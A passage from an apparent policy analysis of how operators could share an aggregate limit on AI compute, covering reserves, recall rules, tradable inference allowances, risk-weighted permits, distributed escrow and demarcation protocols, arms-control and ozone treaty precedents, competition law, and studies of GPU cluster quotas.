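The regulator can hold back part of the limit and release it during the quarter to operators that run short. In the example from the first section, operators A, B and C want 450, 300 and 120 units under a limit of 900.

| Held in reserve | Quota for each operator | Use from quotas | Use from the reserve | Total use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 720 | 0 | 720 |
| 90 | 270 | 660 | 90 | 750 |
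| 300 | 200 | 520 | 300 | 820 |
| 450 | 150 | 420 | 450 | 870 |

A reserve of 90 units raises use by only 30, because A and B supplied the other 60 and would have used them anyway. The regulator has to hold back half the limit to recover all of the stranded quota. A and B are then guaranteed only 150 units each at the start of the quarter, which makes a long training run hard to plan.

A small reserve can still help newcomers and operators whose competitors refuse to sell to them. Burtraw reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency withheld about 2.8% of each year's sulphur dioxide permits and had the Chicago Board of Trade auction them. The companies that would otherwise have received those permits got the revenue but had no say in who got the permits.

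If a regulator hands out its reserve on request instead of by auction, it has to judge competing claims again, and operators will exaggerate their needs as they did for the first quotas.

### Recalling idle quota

A recall rule takes quota away from operators that are not using it. Suppose any operator that has used less than half its quota by the middle of the quarter loses the rest. Operator C has a quota of 300 units and needs 60 in each half of the quarter. If it does nothing to avoid the recall, it loses 240 units at mid-quarter, including the 60 that it still needs.

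To avoid this, C can run 90 units of pointless computation in the first half and bring its use up to 150. If electricity costs 1 per unit and the 60 units C needs later are worth 5 each, C spends 90 to protect 300 of value. C uses 210 units over the quarter and wastes 90 of them, and A is no better off. A base year that moves every year gives C the same reason to waste compute.

An auditor would struggle to prove that C had wasted compute, because a pointless training run can look much like a failed experiment. If the regulator recalled only the quota above the 60 units C expects to need, C would have no reason to waste any, but it would then exaggerate how much it expects to need.

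Paying for returned quota works better. If the regulator pays a price of 2 for each unit returned early, C can return the 180 it doesn't need and earn 360. The regulator can recover the money by selling 150 of those units to A at 2.40 each, which makes it a broker in a permit market. But if the regulator waits until late in the quarter to sell them, A may not have time to use them.

### Bornstein and Bedi's inference allowances

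Two proposals would apply permit trading to AI compute, whereas Plan A's permits cover only the production of new chips and robots. Bornstein and Bedi made one of them in *We Need AI Efficiency Incentives for Accessibility and Sustainability*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Their proposal covers only inference for consumers, because they think a cap on all AI computation would be unrealistic and would harm research.

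A cap on inference alone is nearly the reverse of Larsen and Dean's cap on research. A developer that ran out of allowances could use its chips for training.

Each large company would receive free allowances, measured in units of power, according to this formula:

Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Here Oᵢ is company i's output in FLOP and B is a benchmark for power per FLOP. Cᵢ is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which a regulator could raise for a company that uses clean energy and lower for one that has broken the rules. A company that needs power Eᵢ for each FLOP can perform Fᵢ = Aᵢ ÷ Eᵢ FLOP. Companies may sell or save what they don't use, and face heavy penalties if they exceed what they hold.

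Suppose two companies each produced 300 units of computation last year and the benchmark is 1 allowance per unit, so each receives 300 allowances. The efficient company needs 0.8 allowances per unit, so it can repeat last year's work and sell 60 allowances, or expand to 375 units. The inefficient company needs 1.25 allowances per unit, so it is 75 short of what it needs to repeat last year's work.

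#### Do allowances that grow with output cap the total?

Whether the total is fixed depends on which output the regulator counts. If it counts past output, as in the EU's two-year rolling average, which Bornstein and Bedi mention as an example, the total is fixed for the year, here at 600 allowances, and trading only moves them between companies. But the cap for later years rises with use. With a one-year average, for simplicity, and a benchmark of one allowance per unit, an efficient company that expands to 375 units receives 375 allowances the next year. It needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, so it can then produce 469 units. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient. In this example, a single cut of 20% would lower the benchmark to 0.8 and stop the company from growing.

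They also describe benchmarking as letting each company keep its current output, whatever the others do. On that reading there is no cap, because a company exactly at the benchmark receives as many allowances as it needs, whether it performs 300 units or 3,000. The scheme would then resemble what they call a credit programme, in which companies trade the difference between their performance and a baseline. They say that credit programmes do not cap the total.

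Even a fixed number of allowances would cap power use, not computation. If chips become twice as efficient, the same allowances permit twice as many FLOP. That is reasonable if the aim is to cut emissions, but not if it is to slow AI.

#### What their proof assumes

Bornstein and Bedi claim that their system "provably reduces" computation. In their model, a company that performs x FLOP has a loss (a measure of its model's errors) of x^(−k), where k is positive, and pays a for each FLOP. Without permits, it chooses x to maximise −x^(−k) − ax, which gives:

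x* = (k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1))

With permits, the company can also sell y FLOP at a price b, or buy them if y is negative. It now maximises −x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than its allowance F. The solution becomes:

x* = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is positive. For example, with k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 to 7.1.

The allowance F doesn't appear in the second solution. The whole reduction comes from the price b, which acts like a tax on each FLOP because the company could have sold any FLOP it uses. The proof takes b as given and assumes the company can buy or sell any amount at that price, without requiring purchases across the industry to equal sales. In a real market, b would be zero if the allowances covered all the compute companies wanted to use, and their use would not fall. The proof therefore shows that companies compute less when permits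 are scarce, but the regulator has to make them scarce by issuing fewer than companies would otherwise use.

The proof also treats F as fixed. If the allowance instead grows with current output, then F = βx, where β is the benchmark divided by the company's own power per FLOP. Substituting this into the model replaces a + b with a + b(1 − β). A company at the benchmark has a β of 1 and uses 10, as it would without the scheme. A company with a β of 1.25, like the efficient one above, uses 11.5. The scheme would then increase the computation it was supposed to reduce, because the company would receive more allowances for each extra FLOP than it uses up.

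### Christoph's risk-weighted permits

Christoph starts from a fixed number of permits for high-stakes training runs but gives no formula or figures for the multiplier that makes developers with weaker safeguards use more of them, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose D and E have the same marginal values as before and 300 permits each. If a permit's price is p and D needs 1.5 permits per unit of compute, D pays 1.5p per unit and stops adding compute when its marginal value falls to 1.5p. The price settles at the level where D and E together need exactly 600 permits.

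| | No weights | D needs 1.5, E needs 0.8 | D needs 1.0, E needs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a permit | 5.00 | 4.78 | 5.37 |
| D's compute | 500 | 284 | 463 |
| E's compute | 100 | 218 | 171 |
| Total compute | 600 | 502 | 634 |

The weights work as Christoph intends, since D loses over 40% of its compute because of its weak safeguards. They also make a better evaluation valuable to D, because lowering its weight from 1.5 to 1.0 is worth about 850 after it has paid for its permits, more than twice the total gain from trade in the original example. D could spend that on better safeguards, or on persuading the evaluators that its existing ones are good enough.

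Christoph says independent evaluations would "inform" the multiplier, but doesn't say who would turn an evaluation into a number. If the regulator does it, an official can cut a company's compute by a third by changing a judgement that outsiders can hardly check. Lifland and colleagues likewise worry that a hostile government could punish one company through the subjective scores in their own limits on assessed risk, whereas a rule about compute treats every frontier company alike.

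They would use several outside assessors with as much access as employees, and average their estimates with the same weights for every company. This would prevent a developer from choosing a friendly assessor, but they still expect companies to put pressure on the process. That pressure would shift a median less than an average. If four assessors give D a multiplier of 1.5 and a fifth, under D's influence, gives it 0.5, the average falls to 1.3 but the median stays at 1.5. Neither method helps if all the assessors depend on the industry for work.

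The history of pollution control is also evidence against fine-grained risk weights. Stavins observes that governments have adopted trading in inputs and emissions but not in exposure or risk, although economists' models favour the latter. Monitoring and trading became more expensive as the thing traded got closer to the actual harm. Christoph replies to such concerns that banking regulators already set capital requirements by risk, despite similar problems with measurement and gaming, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. The sulphur dioxide results partly support him, since permits that cost more near cities might have avoided some of the extra health damage. But a regulator can look up how many people live near a power plant, and has no comparable figure for the risk from an AI developer. A few broad categories, fixed before the permits go on sale, would be easier to defend than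 a separate multiplier for each company.

Christoph would enforce the permits through random audits and escalating penalties, so that compliance costs less than evasion. A developer that hides a run needing 100 permits at 5 each saves 500. If the chance of an audit is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 5,000. He also acknowledges that developers might break up their workloads so that no part counts as high-stakes. They would then need no permits, and the fixed total would cover less and less of the compute it was meant to limit.

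### Selling a permit or renting out chips

An operator may have spare chips, spare quota or both. It can sell a permit, which transfers the right to compute, to a developer with idle chips but no quota, or rent out chips to a developer with quota but no chips. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it transferred only the use of the machines. Under an aggregate limit, someone's quota would also have had to cover the computation.

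If rented compute counts against the owner's quota, every rental is also a loan of quota. The total stays within the limit, and the regulator has few companies to watch. But a developer could use far more compute than its own quota allows by renting. The large cloud companies would also need enormous quotas to serve their customers, and they would decide who got to use much of the limit.

If rented compute counts against the customer's quota, each developer's quota covers all the compute it uses, wherever the chips are. The regulator then has to know who the customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes that the US government require providers to identify their customers, as banks do. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers should have legal obligations to help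 enforce AI rules. Neither proposal was written for quotas, but a regulator could use the same records to determine whose quota the compute should count against.

Counting computation against the customer's quota is the better rule for large users, because the customer decides what the chips compute. Doing this for thousands of small users would create too much paperwork, so the provider could hold one quota for all of them. Either way, the regulator should count each unit of computation only once. If it counted each unit against both the owner's quota and the customer's, 200 units of computation would use up 400 units of quota, and part of the limit would go unused.

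A regulator needs a separate rule for contract work. Lifland and colleagues worry that a developer facing a limit on research compute could have an outside company generate training data and send back the results. Under an aggregate limit, the contractor would need quota for this, so total use would stay within the limit, but the developer would benefit from quota it never bought. A regulator concerned only with the total could allow this as another form of sharing. If it also wanted to restrain each developer, it would have to count the work against the developer's quota or, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, forbid developers from buying such data.

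## Can operators share a limit without a central authority?

Trading, reserves and recalls all need a regulator to keep the accounts, and countries may not accept a common regulator. Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s. A company may sell the same stock from computers in several cities, and the computers together must not sell more than the company has, even when the connection between them fails. They can do this without a central computer if each one follows the rules. Competing operators also need a reason to follow the rules and a way to tell when another operator has broken them.

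### Escrow

Databases traditionally prevented overselling by locking the stock record while one clerk worked on an order, so no other clerk could change it. In *The Escrow Transactional Method* (1986), O'Neil proposed setting aside only the amount that the order might need.

Suppose a warehouse has 900 units, and two customers who haven't decided whether to buy ask for 450 and 300. The database puts those 750 units in escrow, so between 150 and 900 units will remain, depending on who buys. The clerk must refuse a third customer who asks for 200, because only 150 are certain to be left. If the first customer then drops out, 450 units return to the general stock. Escrow leaves some stock idle for a while, but customers can count on the units held for them, whatever the others decide.

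O'Neil compares the method to a company doing a deal on several continents. The company would put the money for that deal in a separate account instead of freezing its whole bank account until the deal closed. It could then carry on with its other business, even if a hurricane cut off one of the sites.

In O'Neil's design, a single database still approves or rejects every request for its stock. O'Neil left it to later research to work out how several copies of a database could do this together.

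### Moving a local limit

*The Demarcation Protocol* (Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina, 1994) gives each site its own limit. In the paper's example, two air bases must together keep at least 100 planes. Each base has 80 planes and a local minimum of 50, so it can send away 30 without asking the other. If one base needs to send more, the other must first raise its minimum.

With quotas, the local limits are maximums that add up to no more than the aggregate limit. An operator can always lower its own limit safely, but it can raise it only after another operator has made room. In the example from the first section, A, B and C have 300 units each and want 450, 300 and 120. A transfer from C to A takes four steps:

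1. A asks C for 150 units.
2. C checks that it has not already used more than 150, then lowers its own limit from 300 to 150.
3. C sends A a message granting the 150 units.
4. A receives the message and raises its limit from 300 to 450.

| | A's limit | B's limit | C's limit | Sum of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transfer | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 |
| After C lowers its limit | 300 | 300 | 150 | 750 |
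| After A raises its limit | 450 | 300 | 150 | 900 |

The three operators can now use the 870 units they want, and C still has 30 to spare. B takes no part in the transfer and doesn't need to know about it.

If C's message gets lost, the limits stay at 300, 300 and 150, and nobody can use the missing 150 units. Total use is 720, the same as with fixed quotas, although C has less room if its demand rises. If A had raised its limit first, the limits would have added up to 1,050 until C lowered its own, and a lost message could have left the total that high.

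To prove this, let qᵢ be the limit of operator i, and let T be the number of units that one operator has given up and another has not yet added. When C gives up 150 units, its limit falls by 150 and T rises by 150. When A adds them, T falls by 150 and A's limit rises by 150. So Σqᵢ + T always equals L, and since T is never negative, the limits never add up to more than L. Each message contains the size of the change, not the new limit, so messages can arrive in any order.

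Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina assume for simplicity that sites cooperate, but note that a site may refuse a request for quota or grant only part of it. If it refuses, its spare quota goes unused, but the limit still holds.

The protocol sets the order of the steps in a transfer but not how many units move. Two sites might agree to split their spare units equally whenever one runs low. With three or more sites, all would have to agree on a split while their use kept changing, and Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina concede that it may be easier to let one site decide. Operators could therefore stay within a limit without a central authority and still want one to decide who gets the spare units.

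### Keeping the accounts at each site

Balegas, Serra and colleagues (2015), in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, turned these ideas into a "bounded counter". Every site keeps a copy of a table that shows how many units each site started with, gave to each of the others and used. A site's remaining units are:

starting units + units received − units given − units used

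If A has used 420 units after the transfer, it has 300 + 150 − 420 = 30 left. If C has used 100, it has 300 − 150 − 100 = 50 left.

The copies don't have to match at every moment. Only C can change the entries for what C has given away and used, so C's copy always includes everything that reduces C's balance. C may not yet know about units somebody has sent it. Its copy can therefore show too few remaining units but never too many.

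The table also prevents errors from repeated messages. If A received the instruction "raise your limit by 150" twice, it might raise its limit to 600. The table instead records that C has given A 150 units in total, so receiving that entry twice changes nothing.

Balegas and colleagues programmed sites to request more units before they ran out. A site running low asks one with plenty for half the difference between their balances, and the giver never gives more than half of what it has left. Suppose C has finished its work with 180 units to spare and A has none. A gets 90 units from its first request, 45 from its second after using those, and the last 15 it needs from its third. Giving away half at a time protects the giver if it has misjudged its own needs, but it takes extra requests.

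Tests of the bounded counter ran on Amazon servers in Europe and on both American coasts. When five users drew down a shared stock of 6,000 units, most withdrawals were fast, with occasional delays while a site waited for a transfer. The delays became more frequent as the stock ran out. The bounded counter never let users withdraw more than the total, while an ordinary counter without local limits did, by an amount that grew with the number of users.

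If the connection between sites breaks, each site can keep using its own units, but no units can move across the break. If a site shuts down permanently, the others can use the table to calculate how many units it had left and reclaim them. For AI quotas, reclaiming units this way would suit a bankrupt company. It would be riskier with a country that had only stopped reporting, because its data centres might still be using the quota that the others were reclaiming.

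More recent work still relies on dividing units in advance. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) applies the method to spending budgets that several AI agents share. A unit that one agent spends is no longer available to the others, so agents that can't communicate each need a separate share beforehand. The paper adds records of which agent passed spending authority to which.

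### Estimating demand instead

Internet companies sometimes accept a small risk of exceeding a limit to leave less capacity idle. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a provider with ten data centres that wants to limit one service to a total of 100 megabits per second (Mbps). If it allows 100 Mbps at each centre, total traffic could reach 1,000 Mbps. If it allows 10 Mbps at each, the service can use its full 100 Mbps only when traffic is spread evenly.

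Their solution puts a limiter at each centre to measure local traffic and regularly exchange figures with the other limiters. In the simpler of their two designs, each limiter adds up the latest figures. If the total is over the limit, the limiter blocks a fraction of its own traffic equal to the excess divided by the total.

The operators' figures for total demand are always slightly out of date, so their combined use can exceed the limit. Suppose A, B and C use this method and want 450, 300 and 120 units, within a limit of 900. B's demand then jumps to 500, making the total demand 1,070. B knows this at once and cuts its own use by 16%, to 421. A and C are still working from the old total of 870, so they cut nothing, and the three together use 991 units. Once A and C receive the new figure, they also cut their use by 16%, and combined use falls to 900.

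Raghavan and colleagues tested their second design, which adjusts a local limit at each site, on ten servers across North America with a total limit of 5 Mbps. After 30 seconds, they moved all the demand to four of the servers. Those four used the full 5 Mbps, with occasional bursts above it, whereas they could have used only 2 Mbps in total if each server had been given a fixed tenth of the limit.

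If the limiters lose contact completely, each may act as if it had the whole limit, and ten of them could let through ten times the permitted traffic. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that the limiters fall back on equal shares as connections fail, which protects the limit but again leaves quota unused. In *Fully Decentralized Emulation of Best-Effort and Processor Sharing Queues*, Stanojević and Shorten object that such limiters rely on rules of thumb, which makes their behaviour unpredictable and hard to analyse. They propose two alternatives that they say are more predictable.

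Estimating demand works well for internet traffic because the sender can resend whatever the limiter blocks, and a burst of a few seconds does little harm. It suits AI quotas less well, since nobody can undo a training run that should not have happened. Operators could still estimate demand under an annual limit if they deducted any overshoot from the following month's quota.

The method also depends heavily on honest reports of demand. If B reported a demand of 2,000 but wanted only 500, A and C would cut their use by 65% to make room for computation that B never intended to do. Raghavan and colleagues leave dishonest participants to future work.

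### Operators that cheat

Local limits are harder to abuse than reported demand, but they don't stop an operator from lying. C could promise the same 150 units to both A and B. If each buyer saw only its own message, A and B would both raise their limits to 450, and with C's 150 the limits would total 1,050. To prevent this, the operators could keep a public register of transfers and count a transfer only once it appeared there. B would then see that C had already given the units to A.

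No single party has to run such a register. Blockchains are shared ledgers kept by many computers whose owners don't have to trust each other. *Stingray* (2025) shows how they can process changes to a bounded counter without first agreeing on one order for all transactions. For example, they can process payments from an account this way and still keep its balance from falling below zero.

A ledger can block a payment that exceeds the balance, but it can't stop an AI operator that has used up its quota from running its chips. If the ledger shows that operator A may use 450 units, the others still need a measurement that A can't falsify, such as an independent audit, to find out whether it used 600. They also need a way to penalize cheating, such as cutting their own transfers to A or abandoning the limit.

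### Two treaties that let states move quota

In two treaties, governments agreed to limits that they could redistribute among themselves without a central body approving each transfer. Both required states to tell others about any transfer.

#### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits how much of each group of ozone-depleting chemicals a country may produce. Article 2 lets a country transfer any part of its production limit to another country for one or more control periods, which are usually years. Their total production must stay within their combined limits for that group of chemicals. Both countries must notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms of the transfer and the period it covers.

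If two countries could each produce 300 tonnes of one group of chemicals, for instance, one could transfer 150 tonnes of its quota to the other, which could then produce 450. The secretariat receives the notices but has no power under this paragraph to refuse the transfer. Both countries have to report it, so a country that claimed quota nobody had given it would soon be noticed.

The original, narrower rule covered only countries that had produced less than 25,000 tonnes of the main regulated chemicals in 1986, and only transfers for "industrial rationalization". The protocol defines this as moving production to make it more efficient or to cover shortages after a plant closes. A small producer could therefore shut an uneconomic factory and let another country supply its customers. The protocol also allows members of a regional organisation such as the European Union to pool their consumption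 limits and meet only the combined total.

The US *Code of Federal Regulations* extended the system to companies, which could gain or give up production allowances by trading with another country that had joined the protocol. For a company to gain allowances, the other country had to agree to transfer part of its own production limit under the protocol. The company received the allowances only for the current control period. AI developers could trade in the same way under national caps, with one government lowering its cap before a company in another country expanded.

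#### Tanks and artillery

In the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 22 states agreed in 1990 to limit their weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty divided them into two groups, the members of NATO and those of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each group could have up to 20,000 battle tanks, with separate ceilings for armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The members of each group divided its ceilings among themselves.

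Under Article VII, a state could raise its ceiling if other members of its group lowered theirs by the same amount, in the same category, beforehand or at the same time. It had to give every other party at least 90 days' notice. This order of events is nearly the same as in the demarcation protocol.

States could not move quota from one group to the other, because that would have upset the balance the treaty was meant to create. If NATO left quota for 2,000 tanks unused, the Soviet Union could not use it. The treaty also limited each state to 13,300 tanks, so no member could take over its group's whole allowance. An AI agreement could copy both rules to let allies share quota without strengthening a rival bloc or concentrating all the quota in one country.

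The largest redivision followed the breakup of the Soviet Union, which had a ceiling of 13,150 tanks. At a meeting in Tashkent in May 1992, its successor states allotted 6,400 to Russia, 4,080 to Ukraine and 1,800 to Belarus, and divided the remaining 870 among four smaller states. The Czech Republic and Slovakia later split Czechoslovakia's ceiling of 1,435 into 957 and 478. In both cases the new ceilings added up to the old one.

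These states were dividing a limit they had inherited, which is different from giving up idle quota to help a competitor. Inspectors could also visit their bases and count tanks, an advantage that AI operators may lack. Even so, the treaty depended on its members' willingness to stay in it. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, after which NATO's members suspended theirs.

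### When the operators are companies

Companies that wanted to share a limit without waiting for governments would face problems under competition law. A single company could adopt a voluntary cap like Larsen and Dean's without much difficulty, because it would not need an agreement with its competitors.

A common limit does require an agreement. Suppose A, B and C want to use 870 units in total and agree to stop at 600. They may sincerely want to make AI safer, but, as with a cartel, customers will have fewer services to choose from and will probably pay more for them.

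In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal without asking whether it was reasonable. Good intentions are a weak defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978 when the Supreme Court ruled against its ban on members competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that it could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

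European law also prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development, but it allows exceptions if the benefits are large enough, consumers get a fair share of them and competition survives. In 1999, the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, because buyers would save on electricity and pollution would fall. AI companies would find it harder to justify a limit on total compute, because it would restrict output directly and its main benefit would be a lower risk of accidents that may never happen. The washing-machine makers could still sell as many machines as they liked.

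If a government sets the limit instead, the companies are not responsible for the restriction, and trading raises output. American power companies legally traded sulphur dioxide permits for years. Competition authorities might still worry that regular conversations about spare capacity would help companies coordinate prices. An independent broker could match buyers and sellers without revealing their names. The broker would be a central body of a sort, but with no power over the limit or the quotas.

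Governments can also give companies legal protection. Under the Defense Production Act, an American company that takes part in a government-approved voluntary agreement has a defence against competition claims. The government used the act in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a restriction, even one they couldn't legally agree on privately. The AI company employees who called for "pacing" in their open letter likewise addressed the US government instead of asking their employers to make a deal.

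### How would Plan A settle disputes?

Under Plan A, governments would cap the production of chips and robots, so the caps would not depend on agreement among companies. But no higher authority governs the United States and China, and critics have asked how the two countries would resolve a disagreement.

The plan relies on AI developers making all their research public, so every country can see what the others are doing. It also relies on the countries entering what the AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either side can destroy the other's computing power if it accepts losing its own.

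A forum essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has almost nothing between these two. It cites an episode that the scenario sets in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The scenario's general rule is that countries ban practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

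The essay argues that countries sign agreements to replace this kind of bargaining with something more predictable, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Neither government would want to give its main rival power over its economy without knowing what would happen before anyone used that power. The essay also suggests that the gap may be hard to fill. With only two parties, a vote can end in a tie, and neither is likely to let a third country break it.

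One of Plan A's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include, thought they had made the best choice, and would gladly adopt a better system if somebody proposed one. The author added that even without one, open research and mutual vulnerability would significantly improve on the present situation, and countries could work through their disagreements case by case.

The critic answered that countries might not join at all without the missing structure. A country could also use the power to destroy compute for other purposes. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from destroying both its own compute and America's. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

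The objection is strongest for disputes about which research is too dangerous, because a procedure can't make the evidence clearer. Disputes about quotas are often simpler. Whether a country has lowered its cap by 150 units is a question of fact, and countries can agree on voting rules for future cuts before they know whom those cuts will hurt. The Montreal Protocol's original text scheduled a later round of cuts that would go ahead unless two-thirds of the countries voting, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Under a similar rule for compute, the United States and China might each be large enough to block a change, but the agreed schedule would stay in force during a deadlock.

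Plan A would still produce quota disputes that no measurement could settle. According to the essay, it would allow only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer AI services that keep no record of what users ask. Countries that value privacy would all want a large share of that total, and the essay describes no procedure for dividing it.

If countries disputed a transfer, they could set the contested units aside, as in escrow, until they reached a decision. If A claimed that C had transferred 150 units to it and C denied it, neither could use those units, and the total would stay within the limit. A country might abuse this by contesting every transfer to a rival. To discourage that, the agreement could require any country that contests a transfer to set aside an equal amount of its own quota until the dispute is over.

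## What happened when computing capacity was divided by quota?

Companies and universities have long split clusters of AI chips between teams, and public supercomputer centres award hours to research projects. The United States has drafted quotas for AI chip exports. The clusters come closest to an experiment, because their schedulers log who used what and who had to wait. The export rules mostly show how governments would count compute, because the most elaborate of them never took effect.

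### Teams that share a cluster

A company that trains many models usually puts its graphics processing units (GPUs, such as the H100) into one cluster and gives each team a quota. In *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019) studied two months of logs from such a cluster at Microsoft to learn why jobs waited and why GPUs were poorly used. One reason is that a training job needs all its GPUs at once, preferably close together, so a job that needs eight can't start when only five are free.

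A quota that counts only GPUs doesn't specify where they are. *HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020) reported that some teams in shared clusters waited longer than they would have with a private cluster the size of their quota. Its 2020 slides compare jobs that use the same amount of quota. A job spread over two switches runs 40% slower than one whose GPUs all sit on the same switch inside a machine, and a job spread over several machines takes five times as long as the single-switch job.

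Suppose two teams share two machines with four GPUs each, and each team has a quota of four GPUs. The first team runs four one-GPU jobs, and the scheduler puts two on each machine. The second team now wants to run one job on four GPUs. Four are free and its quota covers them, but they are split between the machines, so a job that should take a day would take five. The team can wait for the small jobs to finish, but four GPUs sit idle while it waits. If the team had its own machine, it could have started at once.

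Sharing caused this delay, even though both teams stayed within their quotas. To prevent it, Zhao and colleagues let each team reserve connected groups of GPUs, such as a whole machine, instead of just a number of GPUs. The scheduler can still lend idle groups to low-priority jobs. In their tests, three existing schedulers made some jobs wait up to 1,000 minutes longer than they would have in a private cluster, and the new reservations eliminated the extra delay.

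Rival AI developers could have the same problem if they pooled their machines. If they kept their own data centres and traded only permits, one developer's small jobs could not fragment another's cluster.

#### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a week of activity on 219 GPUs that a university had divided among 12 groups with fixed monthly quotas. On average, the GPUs used 19.8% of their computing capacity, equivalent to about 43 GPUs running at full capacity. Jobs still had to queue. Most people submitted work between 10 a.m. and noon or between 2 and 6 p.m., and a burst of jobs could use up a group's quota while GPUs elsewhere were lightly used.

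Not all of the other 80% was stranded quota. Few people submitted jobs at night, so part of the idle time was surplus. The cluster also gave each job exclusive use of its GPUs, and many jobs used only a fraction of what they held. Some of the waiting came from the scheduler, which ran jobs in order of arrival, so a job of under half an hour could wait behind one that ran all day. Wang and colleagues blame rigid management in general and don't say how much of the loss came from the quotas.

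Other recent studies show why the cause of unused capacity matters. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that a cluster used 29% of its GPU computing capacity over ten days, while jobs that needed several GPUs waited a median of two days. The paper's account of these findings doesn't attribute the waiting to quotas. *Kant* (2025), which describes a scheduling system for large AI clusters, reports that tenants used their GPU quotas to varying degrees. But in one smaller cluster that served finished models, the scheduler had assigned about 93% of the GPUs and no jobs were waiting, so the remaining 7% were surplus.

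| Study | What it observed | Use of the GPUs | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 219 GPUs with fixed quotas, one week | 19.8% of computing capacity | 47 minutes for short jobs |
| *Plenty of Room in the Middle* | One cluster, ten days | 29% of computing capacity | Nearly 2 hours for one GPU, 2 days for several |
| *Kant* | One inference cluster | About 93% of GPUs assigned to jobs | No jobs waiting |

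The last row isn't comparable with the others, because a scheduler can assign a GPU to a job that barely uses it. A quota on chips in use would count that GPU in full. Under a quota on computation, the university's groups would have appeared to use far less than their quotas.

*Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of why GPUs sat idle in the clusters of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had plenty of idle GPUs in total, but some were scattered across machines or too far apart on the network, some lacked the ordinary processors a job also needs, and users had reserved others. A more generous quota might have helped with the reserved GPUs, but not with the others.

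#### Borrowing that the owner can reverse

Wang and colleagues designed a scheduler that lends one team's unused quota to others and takes it back when that team needs it. Each team labels its jobs "guaranteed" or "best-effort". Guaranteed jobs count against the team's quota. Best-effort jobs use spare capacity, up to twice the team's quota by default, and the scheduler may stop them at any time.

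To decide who gets GPUs back first, the scheduler calculates a score for each team:

score = guaranteed GPUs it has ÷ min(its quota, its guaranteed demand)

Suppose teams A, B and C each have a quota of 300 GPUs and want 450, 300 and 120 respectively. A runs guaranteed jobs on its own 300 GPUs and best-effort jobs on 150 of C's idle ones, leaving 30 free. C's demand then jumps to 250. C takes the 30 free GPUs, which gives it 150 of the 250 it wants and a score of 0.6. The scheduler stops enough of A's best-effort jobs to release another 100 GPUs, which brings C's score back to 1 and leaves A with 350.

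A gains no priority by exaggerating its needs. If it claimed to need 900 GPUs, the formula would still compare its guaranteed GPUs with its quota of 300. Leaving quota idle earlier doesn't hurt C either, because the formula compares what C has with what C needs now.

In simulations based on the logs of about 27,000 jobs, this scheduler used an average of 70.6% of the GPUs' capacity. That was 29.5% better than the best comparable sharing system, and jobs spent 46% less time in queues. A trial on 16 real GPUs shortened the average time to finish a job by 34%. Lending quota accounts for only part of these gains, because the scheduler also predicts how long jobs will take and lets some of them share a GPU. The 70.6% can't be compared directly with the 19.8% that the university's cluster reached, because the simulations didn't replay that week.

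Lending works well here partly because C can get its GPUs back within moments and loses only hours that it didn't want. A limit on the number of chips running at once would work the same way. Under a quarterly limit in FLOP, however, C couldn't recover the units A had already used by stopping A's jobs. C would have to be sure in advance that it wouldn't need them, or A would have to replace them from a later quota.

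It matters even more that each cluster has a single owner. A university can install the scheduler without asking each group's consent, see every job and stop any of them. It gains when any group gets more done. Rival developers would have to let somebody else interrupt their training runs and inspect at least some of their workloads, and a developer that lent compute might be helping a competitor. The cluster studies are therefore good evidence that demand is uneven and that software can move idle capacity quickly, but weak evidence that rivals would agree to share capacity this way.

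#### Credits for lending

Even teams with the same owner may resent lending every week and getting nothing back. *Karma* (Vuppalapati and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system in which users offer the capacity they don't need in each period and earn credits when others borrow it. When capacity is short, users with more credits borrow first. A team that lent heavily in the spring would therefore be among the first to borrow if capacity ran short in the autumn.

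*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) describes a related version in which people bid credits for what they want. In its example, drivers bid for priority each time their cars meet, and the credits one driver spends go to other drivers. Nobody can buy or sell credits for money, so a rich user can't just buy everything.

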